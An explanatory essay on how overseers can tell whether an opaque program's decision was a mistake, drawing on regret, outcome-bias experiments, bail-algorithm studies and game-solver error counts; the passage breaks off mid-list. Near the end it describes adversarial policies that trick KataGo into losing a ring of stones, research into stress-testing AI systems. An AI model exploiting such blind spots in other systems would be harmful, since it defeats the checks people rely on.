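# How to verify whether an automated decision was a mistake when humans cannot check its reasoning

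## What it means for a machine's decision to be wrong

An automated decision is a choice that a computer program makes in place of a person, such as which treatment to recommend or which route a vehicle should take. A person or organization, the overseer, usually remains answerable for the choice and may have to judge whether it was a mistake. The natural way to judge is to look for a faulty step in the reasoning, but many modern programs choose using a neural network with a vast number of learned parameters, or a search through more possibilities than anyone could read, so the overseer cannot retrace a decision that looks poor.

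In a well-known example from March 2016, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest players in the world. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that commentators almost unanimously said no human would play AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before answering, and lost the game. DeepMind's co-founder, Hassabis (2026), writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

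Neither AlphaGo's win nor the strangeness of the move settles whether it was a mistake. A player can win in spite of a bad move, and a strange move can be good. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same odds for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which won that game for Lee. Better evidence came three years later from KataGo, a newer Go program. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a computer review of the game, shows that KataGo would have played one other exchange first and then exactly the same move. This is strong evidence that the move was not a mistake, though the order of play may not have been ideal, and the comparison did not require anyone to understand AlphaGo's reasoning.

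### The parts of a decision

Whether a decision was a mistake depends on the actions available, the information and computing time the program had, and the objective, which is the measure of success the overseer uses to judge it. If any of these changes, the same action may be judged differently.

The first three go into a quantity called regret. Write A for the set of available actions, I for the information at the time and U for the score that the objective gives to an outcome. The expected value of an action, E[U | a, I], is its average score over everything that might follow, with each possibility weighted by its probability. The regret of taking action a is then

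$$\text{Regret}(a) = \max_{a' \in A} E[U \mid a', I] - E[U \mid a, I]$$

Regret is the expected value of the best available action minus the expected value of the action taken, given the same information. It is never negative, and it is zero when no available action had a higher expected value than the one taken.

The formula does not account for computing time. Its maximum is taken over every available action, including those the program had no time to find. In July 2026 KataGo played a match against Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the first game. A move made under those limits may have positive regret even though the program worked exactly as designed. Whether to call that an error depends on whether the overseer is judging the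 move itself or the program's performance within its time limit.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

A hypothetical dispatch program must send an ambulance by the motorway or through side streets, whichever has the shorter expected journey time. Its only information about traffic is that a crash blocks the motorway on one day in ten.

| Route | Motorway clear (90%) | Motorway blocked (10%) | Expected time |
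|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Side streets | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

The program sends the ambulance by motorway, where there has been a crash, and the trip takes 30 minutes. Judged ex post, by what happened, the choice was wrong, because the side streets would have been 15 minutes faster. Judged ex ante, by what the program could know at the time, its regret was zero, because over a hundred such calls the motorway takes about 1,200 minutes and the side streets 1,500. If the program had chosen the side streets that day, everyone would have been pleased, but the choice would still have had an ex ante regret of 3 minutes, the average difference per call.

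Choosing the motorway would have been an ex ante mistake under either of two changes to the example. If the program had already received news of the crash, the motorway's expected time would have been 30 minutes and the regret 15. The choice would also have been a mistake if the ambulance service cared only about arriving within 20 minutes. The motorway misses that target one time in ten and the side streets never do, so the program would have chosen correctly by its own objective but badly by the service's.

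People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which participants learned both what the decision-maker had known and how things turned out. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants gave the physician's decision to operate an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Each participant saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which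 probably reduced the effect.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight of these participants whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they still showed the bias.

The later experiments closed off other readings of the result. The second, with 41 people, tested whether a death simply makes the arguments against surgery loom larger, and found this for some of the decisions only. The third replaced medicine with roulette-wheel gambles, where no hidden fact could excuse or condemn anyone. A man could take 200 dollars for certain or an 80% chance of 300, which is worth 240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Even the choice of the safe 200 dollars scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. (A body of economics called regret theory uses "regret" for this after-the-fact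 comparison with what the other option would have paid. The formula above defines something else, which the spin of the wheel cannot alter.)

In the fourth experiment, the physician only advised on the operation and other staff carried it out. Participants still predicted a more competent physician after a good result, even if they had said that the result should make no difference. The fifth experiment had 111 students, none of whom saw the same case with two outcomes. Another student drew cards for both themselves and the participant, first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one, and each red card paid 20 dollars. Switching decks makes much more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck is mostly red. The student who lost twice had therefore made a better decision than the one who won twice. Yet after two wins,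 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The main result came from a sample of only 20, but it has since been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Ratings of the decision differed between the success and failure versions by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study, which used a different design. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64.

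Outcomes still have some value as evidence. Baron and Hershey's participants knew everything the decision-maker knew, but an overseer of an opaque program seldom does. The program may have used data the overseer never saw, and Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is then some indication that the decision-maker had reason to expect one. When similar decisions recur, their outcomes also help the overseer estimate the odds. A single bad result can justify opening an inquiry, but it is weak grounds for concluding that the decision was wrong.

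### Three claims that sound alike

"The program got it wrong" can mean that its decision was not optimal, that it was worse than a competent human's, or that it was worse than the program's own usual standard. Suppose the best route for an ambulance has an expected time of 12 minutes, and an experienced dispatcher would have picked one with 15. The program picks one with 13, though on similar calls it normally comes within seconds of the best. Its decision was better than the dispatcher's, but it was not optimal and fell short of the program's usual standard. Someone deciding whether to put the dispatcher back in charge needs the comparison with the human, while an engineer looking for a fault will care more that the program did worse than usual.

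Optimality is the strictest standard, and it can be defined clearly in chess. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) counts a move as an error only if it worsens the result the player could have forced with best play on both sides, by turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A strong chess program's preference for another move therefore doesn't prove an error on its own, because both moves may lead to the same result. The same caution applies to KataGo's reservation about move 37. The paper also mentions a softer standard. If two moves both hold a draw but one sets the opponent much harder problems, a player who chooses the other has arguably erred against that opponent, though not against a perfect one.

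The other two claims need a baseline, which is the alternative decision-maker or action that the overseer compares the decision with. If the baseline is a human, someone has to specify which human, what information they have and how much time they get. If the comparison is with the program's usual standard, the baseline is how its own policy (the rule, explicit or learned, that gives an action for each situation) performs on similar cases, so the overseer needs records of those cases.

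### Four explanations for a decision that looks bad

When a decision looks poor, the machine may simply have erred. In the fourth game of the 2016 match, Lee played a move 78 that AlphaGo had not calculated, and 羊城晚报 describes AlphaGo then making a series of elementary errors until it resigned. In the formula, this is positive regret under an objective that the program and its overseer shared.

Or the overseer erred, and the regret was zero or much smaller than it seemed. This happened to the commentators on move 37, who also had trouble judging the rest of the game. The American Go E-Journal reported that AlphaGo's estimate pointed to victory from the midway point, when professionals could not tell who was ahead. Sometimes even the builders cannot tell whether a move was a mistake. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that an early move in the fifth game looked like a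 mistake but could have been an effective new idea. Each game of Go does have a winner, and the results of many games correct the experts. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, points out that medicine often lacks such a check. Doctors may reject a treatment recommendation that is better than any they would give because they think it is bad, and then nobody learns what the treatment would have done.

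Bad luck is the explanation that the ambulance illustrates, with zero regret and a large loss.

Finally, the machine may have pursued a different objective from the overseer's, so that its regret is zero by its own objective but positive by the overseer's. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, not its margin of victory. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. When it gave points away late in a won game, people who judge a Go position by counting points called the moves slack, but the moves may have been sound by the objective DeepMind had set.

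Even experts can rarely tell from one odd move which explanation holds. Shin had a two-stone head start in the 2026 match, and on the third move of the first game KataGo made an approach so unusual that, according to 羊城晚报, he felt like asking for a restart. In *go lives*, Lantz discussed the match with the Go teacher Nate Morse, who had taken the move as a sign that KataGo was running in a special mode for handicap games, in which it chooses aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will probably fail to answer. Shin had a similar thought. Because he expected moves meant to exploit him rather than the best moves, he played too cautiously, then overcompensated and lost. But Morse also said that the organisers had reduced some of the handicap features for this match. The guess about KataGo's objective was therefore shaky at best, and acting on it did Shin more harm than the move itself may have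 done.

The explanations can also combine. An ambulance program with a faulty map can also encounter a crash on its route, and a program with the wrong objective can pursue it badly. Telling an error from a different objective is harder, because the same behaviour often fits several objectives equally well.

### Proving a decision wrong and proving it right

An overseer can prove that a decision was suboptimal by finding one available alternative with a higher expected value, without checking the program's reasoning. If the expected travel time is 3 minutes shorter on side streets than on the chosen route, the regret is at least 3 minutes, whatever other routes exist.

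Proving a decision optimal means ruling out every alternative. When AlphaGo played move 37, there were 36 stones on the 361-point board, so it had 324 other places to play. The value of each depended on the moves that could follow, in a game with around 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions. An overseer who tries 20 of the alternatives and finds none better has shown only that AlphaGo's move is at least as good as those 20. For some problems, a program can also output a certificate that lets a simple procedure confirm the answer without repeating the search, but Go on a full-size board is not one of those problems.

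Finding one better alternative can still be hard. It must have been available to the program at the time, and it must have been better given the information the program had. The fact that the side streets would have taken 15 minutes doesn't show that choosing the motorway was a mistake if it seems relevant only because of the crash. The comparison also requires reliable values for both actions, which human experts have trouble judging in Go.

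The claims about a competent human and about the program's usual standard do not have this imbalance. Each compares the decision with a single baseline, so an overseer who can estimate the value of both can confirm or refute the claim with the same work.

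## How much weight the overseer's disagreement carries

An overseer usually feels that a decision is wrong before estimating the value of any alternative. That feeling is evidence, but how much weight it deserves depends on how often the machine errs and how well the overseer can tell errors from sound decisions. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these two factors.

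Write p for the share of the machine's decisions that are errors. The overseer's detection rate, d, is the share of real errors that they flag, and their false alarm rate, f, is the share of sound decisions that they also flag. The probability that a flagged decision is an error is then

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose an overseer flags 90% of errors and 10% of sound decisions, and reviews 10,000 decisions from each of three machines.

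| Machine's error rate | Errors flagged | Sound decisions flagged | Chance that a flagged decision is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 of 2,000 | 800 of 8,000 | 69% |
| 2% | 180 of 200 | 980 of 9,800 | 16% |
| 0.2% | 18 of 20 | 998 of 9,980 | 2% |

The overseer is equally perceptive in every row, so a flag always multiplies the odds of an error by d/f, which here is 9. But those odds start at 1 to 4 for the worst machine and 1 to 499 for the best. A flag on the machine with the 2% error rate would indicate a probable error only if d/f exceeded 49. Catching every error would raise the chance that a flagged decision is wrong only from 16% to 17%, so the overseer would have to cut false alarms from 10% to below 2%.

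A flagged decision with a 16% chance of being wrong can still be worth reviewing. If an error costs $100,000 and a review that settles the matter costs $5,000, reviewing every flagged decision saves money, because the average review prevents a loss of about $15,500. Reversing every flagged decision without a review would be much worse, because it would undo 980 sound decisions to correct 180 errors.

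Overseers rarely know these rates. In games where perfect play is known, an auditor can count a program's errors directly. An auditor can also measure a reviewer's detection rate on cases with known answers. Without such figures, the overseer has to guess the rates, but the calculation still shows which guess affects the result most.

### Where the false alarms fall

The formula uses a single false alarm rate for all decisions, but the rate varies. An overseer flags a decision when it differs from what they would have chosen. If the machine has searched further or learned from more cases, its correct decisions tend to differ from the overseer's mainly where that advantage matters. Elsewhere the two tend to agree, so false alarms are rarer.

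Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions made by the machine that errs in 2% of cases depend on something it has calculated and the overseer has not. Suppose also that half of the 980 false alarms fall on those 1,000 decisions, and that the error rate and the detection rate are the same in both groups. The overseer's flags are then right about 25% of the time on the other 9,000 decisions, but only 3.5% of the time on the 1,000. The overseer often can't tell which group a decision belongs to, because they don't know what they have missed.

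Go has many examples, because players learn it partly through rules of thumb. According to one proverb, the fourth line from the edge brings influence, the third brings territory and the second brings only defeat. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, describe a game in which AlphaGo put six stones along the second line, gaining 4 points of territory while its opponent, White, grew stronger. Most players would have rejected these moves. But the stones kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo slowly wore down White's influence and reached a winning position.

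Their other example is a sensible objection to a sequence of moves that AlphaGo did not play. Textbooks advised against invading a corner early at the 3-3 point, because the usual sequence gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo invaded early but left out some of the usual exchanges, so it gave away less.

### What later programs found about move 37

Move 37 resembled a common move called a shoulder hit, but it was one line further from the edge than players expected. In the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37?*, a viewer of the broadcast recalls that Michael Redmond, a professional player, put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, apparently assuming that the person entering the moves had misclicked. According to the viewer, the commentators first suspected a misclick, then couldn't understand the move, then called it bad, and finally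 accepted it grudgingly.

Google put the odds of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, which helps to explain why the experts flagged it. The move is one of the first options for KataGo, a stronger program. In the same discussion, KataGo's main developer reports that a recent version of its neural network gives the move a probability of about 25% before doing any search.

The developer also reports that modern programs' evaluation of the game hardly changes across move 37 and the two or three moves after it. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about equally good. The commentators were therefore wrong to suspect a mistake, but the move did not win the game either, as it is often said to have done. Hassabis calls it decisive, which is hard to reconcile with an evaluation that barely changed. By the modern programs' estimates, its regret was close to zero, as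 was that of several less surprising moves.

### When disagreement should count for nothing

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016) drew a much stronger lesson from that game in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*. He argued that if a person thinks one move is best and AlphaGo plays another, the person should conclude that they overrated the first or underrated the second, not that AlphaGo played an inferior move. He compared the professionals who thought they saw mistakes to amateurs who think they see an exploitable pattern in share prices.

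The idea behind this is instrumental efficiency, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work, defines relative to a particular person and domain. An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always achieves at least as much expected utility, by its own preferences, as the best strategy the person can think of. A better strategy may still exist, but the person can't find it. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the person therefore raises a false alarm whenever they say an alternative is better, even if the agent makes many errors that nobody can see.

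The conclusion depends on several premises, and an overseer can question each of them:

1. The agent can conceive of every useful strategy that the person can conceive of.
2. The agent predicts the results of those strategies at least as accurately as the person does. If the person could foresee that it would overestimate something by 10%, the agent should be able to make the same correction.
3. The agent reliably acts on those predictions. The definition says "always", so one bug is enough to break it.
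4. The person judges the strategy by the agent's own preferences, which may differ from the overseer's.

In AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol, Lee's move 78 led AlphaGo into a mistake on move 79, according to messages Demis Hassabis wrote during the game. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) includes those messages. AlphaGo's value network, which estimates its chance of winning, still gave it about a 70% chance at move 79, and the estimate fell sharply only at move 87. For those eight moves, anyone who relied on the estimate would have thought AlphaGo was doing well.

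Yudkowsky added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated the argument. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its moves that looked stupid were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. He still held that in chess, not even the best human could see a flaw in a modern program's play unaided.

The Arbital entry gives a more cautious account of chess programs, describing them as far stronger than any human player but not so strong that every apparent mistake must be clever. An ordinary player should treat the program as efficient, but a grandmaster with hours to study the position need not. Similarly, a large company can do far more than any one person, yet outsiders often spot its mistakes correctly, and its share price may jump when it finally fires a chief executive. A critic's objections can therefore carry weight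 even when the critic is much less capable.

KataGo's developer writes in *What was so great about Move 37?* that professionals still occasionally calculate better than the top Go programs in sharp tactical fights, but that nobody outplays them through better long-term judgment. In FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo falls into a trap that a human would easily see. Humans may therefore be able to improve on a program's moves in some kinds of position but not in others. A professional's disagreement deserves more weight when they can show move by move how a group of stones will die than when they find the overall shape ugly, which was the kind of complaint made about move 37.

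In a reply below the Arbital entry, a commenter, apparently the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, questions how useful the notion is. The commenter had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that relied on an agent's estimates being efficient, which roughly means that the agent is smarter than people in every way. People usually discuss systems that are smarter in some ways. The commenter concludes that assuming efficiency would be sufficient for many interesting results but is necessary for almost none of them. A response in the same exchange concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but defends the notion as a quick answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will miss an option that a human can easily see.

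Christiano's point means that the premises have to hold for the particular matter in dispute. A machine's general strength, shown by a record of good decisions elsewhere, is only indirect evidence that they do. Another commenter on the page guessed that when Google Maps seems to be sending a driver the wrong way, it really is perhaps 40% of the time. With the overseer from the table, that would correspond to a program that errs in about 7% of cases.

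A predictable pattern of errors is better evidence than one odd decision. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts chess programs from 1985 and 2015. A person watching the older program might notice that it moved its queen more often than winning required. Anyone who can predict such a bias has shown that the program is not efficient relative to them, even if they can't say which queen moves were mistakes.

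### Information the machine lacks

An overseer's disagreement carries the most weight when they know a relevant fact that the machine didn't have. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula predicts very accurately whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening, but someone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction, even if they are no better than the formula at weighing the evidence it uses.

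Objections of this kind are rare but can be very strong evidence of a mistake. An error here means any decision that a person with both the machine's information and the overseer's would reverse. If the overseer has such an objection to 10% of errors and only 0.1% of sound decisions, an objection multiplies the odds of an error by 100. Even if the machine errs in only 2% of cases, the objection would then be right about 67% of the time. But the overseer would miss 90% of errors, so the method is good for stopping particular decisions but poor for estimating how many are wrong.

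Reversing the decision does not imply that the program decided wrongly on the information it had, which included nothing about the leg. If anyone was at fault, it was whoever could have supplied that fact and didn't.

In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, used outside knowledge to judge that a real attack was unlikely. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop*, one of his reasons was the small number of missiles. An American first strike would probably have involved far more than five, so the report fitted a malfunction much better than a real attack. The system had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

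Petrov did not need to understand how the system had processed its data, because his reason for doubt came from outside it. But the same article warns against concluding much from a single case. People remember the alarm that a human correctly doubted, while nobody knows how often warning systems worked well and avoided a false alarm. To find out whether overseers generally improve decisions, researchers need a large set of cases, including overrides that went badly.

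### What happens when people override algorithms

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention before trial. The judges could overrule it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining, overruling it in 18% of cases overall.

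By law, the judges were supposed to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Comparing misconduct rates alone would confuse skill with leniency, because a judge may overrule the algorithm simply to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

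The records do not show this directly, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss court or commit a new offence. Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar groups of people. Some judges released nearly all their defendants below a given risk score, so almost all of those defendants' outcomes were on record. The researchers fitted a line through defendants' misconduct rates at different judges' release rates and extended it to a 100% release rate to estimate the misconduct rate for the full group. They repeated this for a range of risk scores.

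The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone (standard error 6.1 percentage points). On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release (standard error 14.1 points). The people those judges detained must on average have been less risky than the people they released. Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, and releasing everyone would have lowered it to an estimated 14.7%.

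The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Luck does not seem to explain the differences, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and the defendants involved had similar recorded characteristics. The most likely difference is in how the judges used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

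So outside information helped the judges who could tell which of it mattered, but for most of the others it added noise. The algorithm added up points for things like age and previous arrests, and the judges had been trained in how it worked, so the problem was not that they couldn't understand it. But they usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so an overseer with more time to investigate might do better.

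The judges may also have had other aims, but the result changed little when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society. Angelova and colleagues published the journal version in 2025 with the same main findings.

Angelova and colleagues review studies from other fields, which have mixed results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who often overruled a hiring algorithm ended up with worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most of doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification in how patients responded to treatment. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

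Public pressure did not make the bail judges' disagreement more informative. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

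An overseer's agreement can mislead too. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that this happened even when the algorithm's risk predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who goes against it may, for instance, expect more blame if things go badly. Such a judge will let some errors pass that they would otherwise have flagged, so their agreement is weak evidence that the algorithm was right. Asking overseers to record their own choice before they see the machine's would avoid this, but only where they can make a reasonable choice without it.

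## Counting mistakes where perfect play is known

In some games, an overseer can determine whether a move was a mistake without relying on their own judgment, because a computer has worked out the result of every relevant position under perfect play. Chess endgames are the best-known example. An endgame tablebase lists whether the player to move will win, draw or lose each position if neither side makes a mistake. Public tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

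### Working backwards from the end

A program builds a tablebase backwards, by a method called retrograde analysis. For king and rook against king, it lists every legal position and marks the checkmates as losses for the player to move. Then it applies two rules repeatedly until they label no more positions. If any move leads to a position where the opponent loses, the player to move wins. If every move leads to a position where the opponent wins, the player to move loses. The remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program has to finish the smaller tables first.

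No step relies on an opinion about good play, so the results can contradict expert judgment. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on game-playing programs, notes that correct endgame play is sometimes highly artificial and counter-intuitive.

Regret is easy to calculate from such a table. Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, always from the viewpoint of the player to move. If V(s) is the value of position s under perfect play, and action a leads to position s′ with the opponent to move, then

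$$\text{Regret}(a) = V(s) + V(s')$$

The plus sign appears because the opponent's gain is the player's loss. A move that keeps a win has a regret of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that turns a draw into a loss has a regret of 0 + 1 = 1.

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, measure regret this way because ratings and match results only compare players with one another. For example, Shin Jinseo beat KataGo 2–1 in their 2026 match, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, but we can't tell from that score how many mistakes either side made. Boige and colleagues also separate regret from the accuracy of a program's estimates. A program that overrates every position by the same amount still ranks the moves correctly, so its regret is zero.

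Counting errors requires more than knowing who should win from the starting position. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists checkers as "weakly solved", which means that researchers know the result and a strategy that secures it from the start. That strategy may not cover positions that arise only after a mistake, but a strong solution covers those too. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) describes a strong solution for a small game, with a solver that finds a perfect move from any position in under a millisecond.

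The table also needs checking, since a bug in the program that built it could make its verdicts wrong. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) built its own chess tables, then compared the number of positions with an independent public count and the longest forced win with a figure from a 1970 doctoral thesis.

### Error counts in awari and chess

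Awari is an African game in which two players move 48 stones around 12 pits and try to capture more than half of them. Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari Is Solved*, solved the game by working backwards through 889 billion positions, which took 144 processors 51 hours. They then checked eight games between Marvin and Softwari, two programs that had met at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Marvin had chosen a correct move in only 82% of cases and Softwari in 87%, although observers had expected nearly perfect play.

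An error was any move that led to fewer captures than possible, even if it didn't change the winner. Marvin lost an average of 0.27 stones per move and Softwari 0.25. Romein and Bal estimate that at this rate the programs would lose to the database by about 27 stones to 21. Both programs had perfect databases for positions with up to 34 stones, and the games stopped there, so the percentages cover only positions outside those databases.

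Marvin was the less accurate program but won the tournament, including the deciding game, in which it made 13 wrong moves. The published commentary on that game also contained errors. It marked one of Marvin's moves as a mistake and recommended another, but according to the database, Marvin's move was correct and the recommended one would have lost a stone.

Chess programs do much better in simple endgames. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. They defined a mistake as Anderson and colleagues did, so a slow win was as good as a fast one. Without looking ahead, Leela's strong neural network made 47,581 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions, or about one in 430. With a search of 400 simulations per move, it made 714, or about one in 29,000. With the same search in three-piece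 positions, it made no mistakes.

A little search can also replace a right move with a wrong one. In one position, Leela's network alone ranked a winning pawn move first. With up to 1,600 simulations, the search chose a king move that only draws, because the network had overrated the resulting position. From about 2,700 simulations on, Leela searched far enough ahead to choose the pawn move again.

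In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller added five-piece endgames and a second leading program. Without search, Stockfish erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. When White had a queen and a rook against a single pawn, 87% of Stockfish's errors came in positions where White was attacking the pawn, though human players rarely miss a chance to take it. These errors occurred in only 0.26% of the won positions in that endgame. Stockfish normally does search, and in the four endgames where the researchers allowed a search of up to 400 positions, both programs made far fewer mistakes.

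### KataGo against an exact solver

No computer can solve Go on a full-size board, but some late positions split into separate small fights. An exact solver can analyse each fight and combine the results. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to check KataGo on 22 published puzzles and on easier positions derived from them. White can win each of the 22 puzzles by half a point with perfect play.

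| Positions | Number | Correct moves, network alone | Correct moves, with a small search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| The same puzzles with clearer borders | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The easier positions often had four to ten winning moves, while the original puzzles had one or two. A percentage of correct moves therefore means little without a measure of difficulty. Anderson and colleagues found that difficulty matters for human chess players too, measuring it as the share of available moves that are mistakes. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, erred more often when 90% of the moves were mistakes than amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were.

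Small error rates also add up over a game. Husna and Müller had KataGo play winning positions from the third row against the exact solver, and it kept the win in 90.8% of matches. A player with a 98.3% chance of finding each right move has only about a 90% chance of finding six in a row, and a perfect opponent exploits any mistake that gives up the win.

More search did not reliably help KataGo find winning moves. The researchers doubled its search ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visited positions per move, and the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move as the search continued. Its estimates for the two moves were similarly high, so they gave little basis for directing the extra search. In another puzzle, it never identified the only winning move, and after 25,600 visits almost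 all its search went to a losing one. If an overseer reruns the program with more time and gets the same answer, that is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct than it seems.

### Small agents trained for the purpose

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested whether AlphaZero's training method leads to perfect play in two games with exact solvers. They trained their own small agents, so their figures don't describe DeepMind's program. In Connect Four, the agents' moves matched the solver's 78.5% of the time, and each of the 60 games had at least one mismatch. But the solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so some of these mismatches may not have affected the result.

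The other game was Chomp. Players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses. On square boards, where the first player can win with a simple symmetrical strategy, the agent matched the solver on every winning turn in the sample games. On a 10×11 board, it matched the solver on only 47.4% of moves, and its first move was wrong in all 60 games.

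Kong and colleagues then added the solver's answers to the training. The new agents played all 60 games on the 10×11 board perfectly. But they still chose wrongly in 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves, so the perfect games showed only that the agents could handle the positions their own play produced.

### Blunders that an opponent can provoke

An opponent can steer a game towards the positions a program handles worst. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to do this. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary then won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although the adversary loses to human amateurs.

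It wins by inducing KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, a search that takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

People can learn to use the attack without a computer's help. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, won more than 90% of games this way against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

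People can confirm these blunders without a solution to Go, because the capture happens on the board. A person who sees the danger in time can point to a move that would have saved the ring and test it by playing out the variations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

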